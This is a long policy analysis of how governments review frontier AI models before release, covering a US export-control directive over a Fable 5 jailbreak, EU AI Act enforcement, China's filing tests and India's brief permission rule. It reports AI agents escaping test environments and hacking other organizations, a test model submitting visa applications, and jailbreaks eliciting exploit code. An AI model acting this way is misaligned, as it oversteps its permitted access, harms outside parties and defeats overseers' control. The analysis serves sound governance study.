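The legal instrument was an export control. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a marketing agency's guide and so a weak authority on law, identifies it as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce can use such a letter to tell one company that particular exports now need a license, without writing a general rule. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive could apply within Anthropic's own offices. An export control was poorly suited to the job because it restricts access by nationality, and a trick for getting past a model's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal.

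Such a trick, known as a jailbreak, prompted the directive. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was Amazon's contact in the government, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

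Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker who knew about Amazon's technique lost no capability when Fable 5 was shut off, because the attacker could have used a model already on sale.

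These are Anthropic's own tests, and it has an interest in the results. Even if every result is correct, there is a reasonable argument for the directive. Only the safeguards kept users of the public model from abilities that, in Anthropic's words, exceed those of "all but the most skilled human security experts." A minor flaw in the safeguards three days after launch could have been the first of several, and officials who waited for a serious one might have learned of it from an attack. This supports a short precautionary pause much better than a worldwide shutdown with no end date, and officials would have been more convincing if they had put the argument in writing.

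According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and wanted Fable back in general release "as soon as possible." On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

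The return had other conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reported. Anthropic publicly promised government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and significant computing power.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a recall, since the model had already been out for three days. Its return looks much more like licensing, the top rung of the ladder. The Commerce Department had imposed a license requirement, officials from its testing center CAISI examined the old and new safeguards, and the model stayed off the market until the department was satisfied.

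### GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. The administration cleared the model for broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress.

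| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government's instrument | Export-control directive | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Immediate effect | Offline for all users | Small group of partners only |
| Publicly known reason | Jailbreak that Amazon found | No specific finding |
| Time until clearance | 18 days | 12 days from the limited launch |
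| Publicly known conditions | New classifier and promises to cooperate | None |

GPT-5.6 is the clearer example of review before release, but the reasons for its review are less clear. Officials had a specific, though weak, complaint about Fable 5, but nobody outside the government and OpenAI knows what worried them about GPT-5.6 or what persuaded them to stop worrying.

### From the unpublished framework to the SI Force

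The June order set a deadline of about August 1 for the voluntary framework, and the administration roughly met it. On August 4, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were heading to the White House to go over the finished tests, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). The White House didn't publish the framework. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

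On September 29 the White House unveiled an executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence," the administration's preferred name for AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding." SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, which contained four commitments but no dates.

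Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Those topics go beyond the June order, which covers only hacking.

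Congress has given the SI Force no regulatory powers. It can coordinate agencies, make requests of companies and warn them, but only a department with legal powers can compel them, as Commerce did in June. Its first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force has nevertheless talked like a regulator. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report and fix rogue behavior by their models, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, an incident described in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

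On December 3 the companies and the task force agreed on dates for the accord's commitments, which remain voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its independent board members should, if possible, have met to check whether the company is keeping its promises. The White House published the list through an account on X.

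The auditor deadline, which has attracted the most attention of these dates, is only for hiring auditors. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit, and no release depends on one. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and release a model on January 2 that the auditor had never seen. So even if all six companies keep the promise, that alone will not ensure a review before release. Hiring auditors could still be useful preparation, since an auditor who already knows a company's systems could start faster under a later law.

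### Could a developer have refused?

Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the June directive. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have refused a request, or whether any large developer can stay out of a nominally voluntary framework.

Developers had already seen how the government might respond to a refusal. In February, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that limited the military's use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk," and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian," but in April an appeals court refused to lift it, according to Tom's Hardware. When OpenAI received its request in June, it had to consider both this dispute and the shutdown of a rival's best product.

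OpenAI may not have acted out of fear, since large developers have their own reasons to cooperate. Just Security argues that the leading companies gain from helping to decide who counts as a trusted partner, because this gives them some of the state's legitimacy and helps keep competitors out. OpenAI itself had said it would push for mandatory evaluations. Customers may also add pressure. Security executives interviewed for TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* expected buyers to treat participation as a sign of trustworthiness, which could turn a voluntary test into an unofficial requirement without any threat from the government.

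Altman's complaint is the best evidence on this point, because a company that valued the request for its own sake would not have called it bad news. OpenAI would probably have launched broadly on June 26 if it had felt free to, although nobody knows how the government would have responded.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute concluded that companies that don't submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. But Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and it received the directive anyway. This is a worse lesson for other developers, since it means that taking part doesn't secure a release. Londoño (2026) also says in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that nobody in the industry had expected the government to use export controls this way.

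The reviews were therefore mandatory in practice, at least for developers that sell access to their strongest models worldwide. Within hours, Commerce can make such a product nearly impossible to operate. It has much less power over a model whose weights are already public, which is a weakness in a scheme meant to control dangerous abilities.

### The case for the administration

The administration's concern had a real basis. InfoQ reported that by June, Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but was less sure about the practical gain in finding them. Even so, a tool that can find thousands of serious flaws gives an advantage to whoever gets it first,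 so it is sensible to give defenders access first.

Congress had passed no frontier AI bill by December, so an administration that waited for a statute would have had only the developers' goodwill to rely on all year. Instead, the administration issued an order within about two months of the Mythos announcement and acted on the Amazon report within days of Fable 5's launch. It also lifted its controls fairly quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI both had their models back or cleared in less than the 30 days in the order. BGR called the voluntary framework a "workable starting point," which fairly describes the plan as it stood on June 2.

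Some critics object less to the reviews than their headlines suggest. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Londoño, by contrast, opposes drug-style approval for AI altogether, but still thinks it would be better than the reviews, because a drug regulator has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks.

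Most of the dispute is about how the government used its power. Urgency is a much better excuse for its conduct in June than in December, because an administration with three days' notice of a possible danger can't be expected to publish a procedure before acting. By August the administration had written a procedure but chose to keep it secret.

### How the scheme performs

The best result of the executive reviews was their speed. One took 18 days and the other 12, including the time Anthropic needed to build a new safeguard. But neither company had a deadline, so neither could plan around those times. On June 20, prediction markets put the chance of Fable 5's return by July 1 at 57%, according to Digital Applied, so customers who had built products on the model could not count on having it back by then.

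The scheme also changed two releases, which is the most important kind of evidence that it reduced risk, but the size of the reduction is unclear. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier blocked a technique that attackers could still use on older models. The staged launch of GPT-5.6 gave its partners a head start of at least 12 days. The benefit could be large or small, depending on whether they used the model to find and fix serious flaws or spent the time on trials and paperwork. No public figures show how they used the time.

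On evidence the scheme does poorly. The first restriction relied on a private company's report, and it came about seven weeks before the classified tests were due. Commerce, which the June order had limited to a consulting role, imposed it. Londoño noted in mid-July that there had been no report of an expert-led evaluation behind the decision. Officials also had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things:

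- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first. Companies have an obvious reason to be lenient when they write the scale for judging their own failures, but officials using even a lenient scale would have had to explain what Fable 5 added.

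The reviews do even worse on predictability. Developers didn't know that export controls were possible, what would trigger them or what would end them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in the national-security law publication Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice. Formal licensing would at least give applicants a standard to meet. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that nobody clearly has the final say. Sacks left his post as AI czar in March but still helped delay the order in May. In June, Axios described a clash between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, over who should handle the response.

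Whether the government treated the two developers equally is hard to judge from two cases. Some of the difference has an innocent explanation, since Fable 5 was already public and had a reported jailbreak, while OpenAI could still change its plans. But Commerce didn't restrict GPT-5.5 or the other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic makes people suspicious, although the administration's allies deny that it played any part. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical worse uses of the same discretion, such as choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The government could make that choice in secret, and no published rule would forbid it.

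Anthropic received almost no due process. It got no written explanation of the security concern and no hearing before the directive took effect, and it regained access to its market by negotiating with the officials who had cut it off. Going to court would probably not have helped in time. If Digital Applied is right that the directive was issued under the Export Control Reform Act, that act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary court review of agency action. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also suggested that litigation would be slow, because the designation was still in place months after the dispute began. The company therefore had good reason to settle quickly, whatever it thought of the evidence.

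### What secrecy hides

There is a reasonable argument for keeping part of the framework secret. If the government published its test tasks, developers could train models to pass them, and if it published a precise threshold, they could keep their models just below it. Attackers might also learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These concerns do not apply to the rest of a review procedure, because publishing the name of the deciding official, the deadline or the route for an appeal would not help anyone evade the tests or carry out a cyberattack.

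Without those basics, outsiders can't interpret even an uneventful launch. If a developer releases a strong new model on schedule, reviewers might have tested it thoroughly and found nothing, asked for changes that the developer made quietly, or run out of time. The developer might also never have submitted the model. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, though each calls for a different verdict on the scheme. Members of Congress are not much better informed, and several senators had to write to the administration to ask for critical information about the framework.

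The secrecy also affects companies unevenly. The four developers invited to the August meeting have presumably seen enough of the framework to plan around it, but a newer competitor may not learn the rules until it has a model ready to release.

The most important unknown may be whether the government promised anything in return. A clause protecting developers that complete the tests from a sudden export-control order would fix much of what went wrong in June. Without one, a developer could submit its model, wait the full 30 days, address every concern the testers raised, and still receive such an order three days after launch.

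## The EU and Chinese rules already in force

The White House kept its testing framework secret, but any developer can read the European and Chinese rules for AI models before it starts training. In the EU, the developer examines its own model for catastrophic dangers and releases it when ready, though officials can step in. In China, a developer must wait for an official decision before opening a chatbot to the public, and the review mostly covers what the chatbot says. India announced in March 2024 that untested models would need government permission, but dropped the requirement after two weeks.

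### From training run to release in the EU

The strictest duties that the EU's AI Act places on general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk," meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Developers who publish a model's weights under an open-source license still have these duties.

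The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The cluster of 10,000 chips that would need about four months to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would pass the EU's lower one in under 12 days. A developer planning a four-month run on that cluster would therefore have to give notice about three months before the run ended, even if it waited until the last permitted day. But the notice only has to show that the model qualifies, so officials learn little from it about what the model will be able to do.

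A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. After the Commission designates a model, the developer must wait six months to ask for a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class.

Developers of these models have four main duties beyond those that apply to all general-purpose models:

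- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

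The Act leaves the details to a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers may show compliance in other ways. Those that do must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate, which gives most developers a reason to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta declined.

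The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. The developer decides in advance what level of each risk it would accept. It then tests the model and may go ahead only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. It must usually bring in qualified outside evaluators, but it can skip them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The developer chooses these evaluators, the weakness that Kalkar and colleagues found in outside evaluations generally.

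The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. It must also give the developer's reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Under the Code, officials must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives a slightly stricter deadline, describing the report as due before the model goes on the market.

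Neither the Act nor the Code requires the developer to wait for an answer after sending its report, or to get the AI Office's approval at any point. A company could send the report in the morning and release the model at noon. The report is still useful because it records why the developer thought the model was safe before anyone knew how the release would turn out, and officials can compare that reasoning with later incidents. But if the report arrives on launch day, officials have no chance to disagree before release.

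### What the Commission can do about a model

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. During that first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

European Commission officials can now demand information about a model and, if they need more, evaluate it themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity. The test questions can therefore stay hidden while the procedure is public,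 which answers one of the arguments for secrecy in the US scheme.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with the developer, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to the Commission's choice of expert.

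Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to mitigate risks if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. It may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in sales would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with sales below €500 million.

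The July regulation contains the power closest to a veto before release. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The second condition could prevent the Commission from blocking a dangerous model whose developer followed every rule, but this gap may be small in practice because failing to reduce a systemic risk is itself a breach.

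Lack of information is a more serious obstacle. Officials who receive the Model Report on launch day have little basis for issuing an order before then. They would have to learn of the danger from a leak, an incident or an earlier exchange with the company. An order after launch would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

Developers have much better legal protection in this system than Anthropic had in June. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to the documents it relied on. Outside lawyers and technical experts can see confidential material that the company can't. However, the Commission can issue an urgent order before most of these steps, so a developer in Anthropic's position could still lose its market before arguing its case.

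The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Before model access became mandatory, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 people have to read reports from every covered developer, follow up incidents and build a testing program. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models suggests that they are still working out some of their methods.

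### The first cases and the research exemption

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations. The two companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays Euronews' account. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape. On October 9, the scientists who can alert the Commission to dangerous models held a special meeting on loss of control, according to the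 Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The investigations may fail because the Act applies to models on the EU market and excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds this exclusion in both the definition of a general-purpose model and the provision on scope. The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover testing.

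People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Several parts of the rules support them:

- The duty to notify can arise during training, so the Act must apply in some way before release.
- Developers have to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.
- The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the whole life of a model as one. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarizes them as applying the duties from the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.
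- An exception for models in purely internal use doesn't extend to those with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, even if the agent breaks into a real company's servers.

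The Commission's side has the better argument about a model that the developer later sells. If nothing before the sale counted, the duty to assess risks from development would cover almost nothing. The argument is much weaker for a research model that never leaves the company. If a model was already on the EU market when the developer ran the test, an exemption for work done before market placement would not obviously help the developer. The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved and their status at the time of the test.

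The dispute matters beyond these two companies. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office can know for months that a frontier model is in training and have no say over how the developer tests or contains it. The EU's rules call for developers to examine loss of control, but they would not cover a model that escapes before anyone has decided to release it, which is the danger Rep. Jacobs gave as a reason for starting review early.

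Politics may also limit enforcement, since both companies are American. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had with the EU's rules for digital markets.

There is little evidence so far that the EU rules have reduced risk. Four months into enforcement, the Commission had opened no formal case against either company, and there was no public record of it delaying, restricting or stopping a release. The clearest sign of an effect is that OpenAI, according to Euractiv, notified the EU under the AI Act of its agent's intrusion. This counts slightly against the view that testing lies outside the Act, although a cautious company might report an incident without conceding that it had to. Having to write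 a Model Report may also have led developers to run more tests or add safeguards, but outsiders can't tell because the full reports go to the AI Office.

### China's filing system

Seven Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The measures took effect that August. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The measures don't describe this filing as a license, but the CAC and its provincial offices have built an approval system on it. A public chatbot normally goes through these steps:

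1. The developer assesses the service itself or hires an outside firm to do so, following a government standard.
2. It submits the results, along with information about the training data and safeguards, to the provincial office of the CAC.
3. The provincial office checks the file and tests the model.
4. The national CAC reviews the case, and if it accepts the filing, the service receives a number and can open to the public.

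The Chinese review applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Models used only for research, by a company's own staff or by foreign customers are exempt. Apps that call an already registered model go through a lighter local registration. As the measures are worded, publishing a model's weights is not in itself a public service. A developer that publishes weights without also running a chatbot therefore appears to avoid the review, even though this form of release is the hardest to reverse.

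*Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* sets out what the examination covers. TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, published this standard in February 2024, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 keeps the same approach. Developers must build three question banks and test the model on samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
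| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the generated content acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The first bank must cover 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "core socialist values," such as inciting people to overthrow the state or promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccuracy in uses where mistakes have serious consequences. Developers must also sample their training data for illegal and harmful material.

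The third test is a sensible addition that many Western proposals lack. It requires the model to answer ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by refusing everything sensitive. The test therefore limits false alarms by the model's safeguards.

Pass marks based on average scores work well for harms that are serious only when they are frequent, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 questions in a test bank cover a particular risk. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that failed all ten could still score 99%. A regulator worried about offensive answers can accept that, since one more offensive answer does little harm. If the ten questions were about making a pathogen more contagious, the regulator could not rely on that score.

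The official examination is harder to predict than the published standard suggests, because officials judge answers about politics and have discretion over what counts as acceptable. McMorrow and Hu (2024), in the Financial Times report *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, described officials putting batches of questions to models from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. An employee of one developer told them that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

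Such accounts are the best evidence that the review changes what developers release. Developers retrain models and add filters until the service passes. By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The system can therefore process hundreds of services a year, but it is hard to judge from these counts how strict the review is, because the CAC doesn't publish a matching count of rejections or withdrawn applications.

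If a provider breaks the rules after launch and no other law sets a penalty, the measures let the authorities issue warnings and order the provider to correct the problem. The authorities can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

### Catastrophic risks in the Chinese rules

The 2024 standard mentions catastrophic risks in a general passage outside the tests. It tells providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for use of their models in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. These dangers are not among the 31 risks, so the pass marks don't cover them. In September 2025, Chinese standards bodies published version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses weapons and loss of control at greater length but imposes no duties.

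China's more recent rules have mostly dealt with other subjects. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists targeted rules on generative AI services, labels on AI-made content, human-like chatbots and AI agents. The report recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Developers would set thresholds in advance and use the results to help decide whether to restrict or postpone the model.

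People from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed to their report, though it doesn't necessarily reflect the Chinese government's position, and Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the EU's scientific panel. Experts in both systems therefore recommend much the same tests. The EU legally requires developers to run them, while China's filing system still mainly scores content.

A US government test illustrates the difference this makes. CAISI (2025), in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, examined models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that must follow the filing rules because its chatbot is open to the public in China. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. CAISI is part of a rival government with an interest in that result, and it tested the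 model without the Chinese service's filters. But people outside China mostly use DeepSeek's models without those filters, and no part of the filing process is designed to examine the models in that form.

### India's two weeks of required permission

On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory on AI. Platforms would need the government's explicit permission to offer unreliable or still-untested AI models to people in India, and they had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The advisory came a week after a public row over an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

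The advisory named no test, examiner or deadline for a decision. It was also unclear which law allowed the ministry to demand permission. Every language model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could have applied to all of them. After startups protested, the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the requirement applied only to large platforms, but the advisory contained no such limit.

On March 15 the ministry issued a replacement without the permission requirement. Platforms were to warn users that such models might be unreliable. India had no public body able to test advanced models at the time, and it announced an AI safety institute only the following January. If the ministry had enforced its first text, companies would have had to keep their models from Indian users until a testing office was set up and standards were written.

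The Indian episode shows how quickly a requirement can collapse when it is imposed before officials have the means to carry it out. Cantwell's proposal for US audits against NIST standards that don't yet exist risks the same failure on a larger scale. The episode was too short to show whether Indian officials could have run a licensing scheme with preparation.

### What each regime means by review

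| | EU | China | India, March 1–15, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the review examines | Systemic risks of the model, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Mostly what a public service says, along with its training data | Not specified |
| Who examines it | The developer and evaluators it hires; the Commission if it chooses | The developer or a firm it hires, then provincial and national regulators | Nobody named |
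| If officials don't respond | Release goes ahead | Launch waits | Launch waits |
| If the model fails | Mitigation, restriction or recall, with fines for refusal | No public launch until the developer fixes it | No procedure |
| Evidence of effect | Requests for information and an incident notice; no publicly known change to a release | Hundreds of filings; reports of failed attempts and retraining | Permission rule dropped after two weeks |

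Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek have kept releasing competitive models under China's filing system, which weakens the claim that no government could examine AI products before launch without halting the industry. But China can handle so many services because each examination takes officials little work. Developers do much of it themselves, and an official can judge an answer about politics in seconds. Testing whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon takes specialists and, for some questions, laboratory trials. A frontier regime would have far fewer models to examine, though, perhaps dozens a year compared with hundreds of services in China.

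The EU has the opposite problem. Its Code covers the right dangers but gives officials no guaranteed time to act on what developers report. A small amendment could fix much of this by making the full Model Report due 30 days before release. The AI Office could then read it, question the developer and use its urgent powers in time to keep dangerous weights from spreading. The amendment would also have to state that the Act applies to a finished model before it goes on the market. Otherwise, a developer could respond to the AI Office's first question by citing the research exemption.

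## Scope: which models and which events trigger review

Lawmakers have to decide which models a law covers and which events trigger a review. Thirty days with a Model Report won't help officials if the law doesn't cover the dangerous model, or if the model does harm before anyone plans to release it. Lawmakers can define the covered models by the computing power used in training, the developer's size, the model's measured abilities or an official's decision. Most proposals combine at least two of these.

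### Counting computing power

A developer can estimate the computing power for a language model before training starts:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

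Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (4×10¹³), or 9.6×10²⁵ operations. That is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 4% below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the sponsors' June draft with state laws, finds the same 10²⁶ threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

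The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and further training strengthens whatever worked. If this takes another 10²⁵ operations, the total rises to 1.06×10²⁶, over the higher threshold. The model counts under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A law that counted only the original training run would miss this model, even though reinforcement learning can add much of a model's skill at long tasks such as hacking.

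The July text is still ambiguous about whether to count the operations used to generate tokens during reinforcement learning or only those used for training. Suppose the model generates ten tokens for every one that the developer trains it on. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations. If only training counts, reinforcement learning adds about 2.3×10²⁴ operations and the model stays under 10²⁶. The bill's wording more naturally includes both, but a regulation should make that explicit.

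A developer could also avoid the threshold by dropping 2.5 trillion of the 40 trillion tokens, about 6%. That would bring total compute down to exactly 10²⁶, and the bill applies only above that. The model would probably be almost as capable.

### Distillation and cheaper training

The more serious weakness of a compute threshold is that small models can have dangerous abilities. They can gain them through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. A distilled model with 30 billion active parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs only 3.6×10²³ operations, less than 0.4% of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and less than 4% of the EU's. It won't match the stronger model at everything, but it may learn the particular skill that worried the reviewers.

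In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that one US official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, proposes a channel for developers to report distillation attacks to a government agency. Officials could also use these reports to decide which small models to examine.

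The FRONTIER Act deals with distillation only after something has gone wrong. An emergency order against one model would also apply to later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the original developer and those working with it, not an unrelated company. The computing power used to train the original model doesn't count toward whether a distilled model meets the bill's definition of a frontier model.

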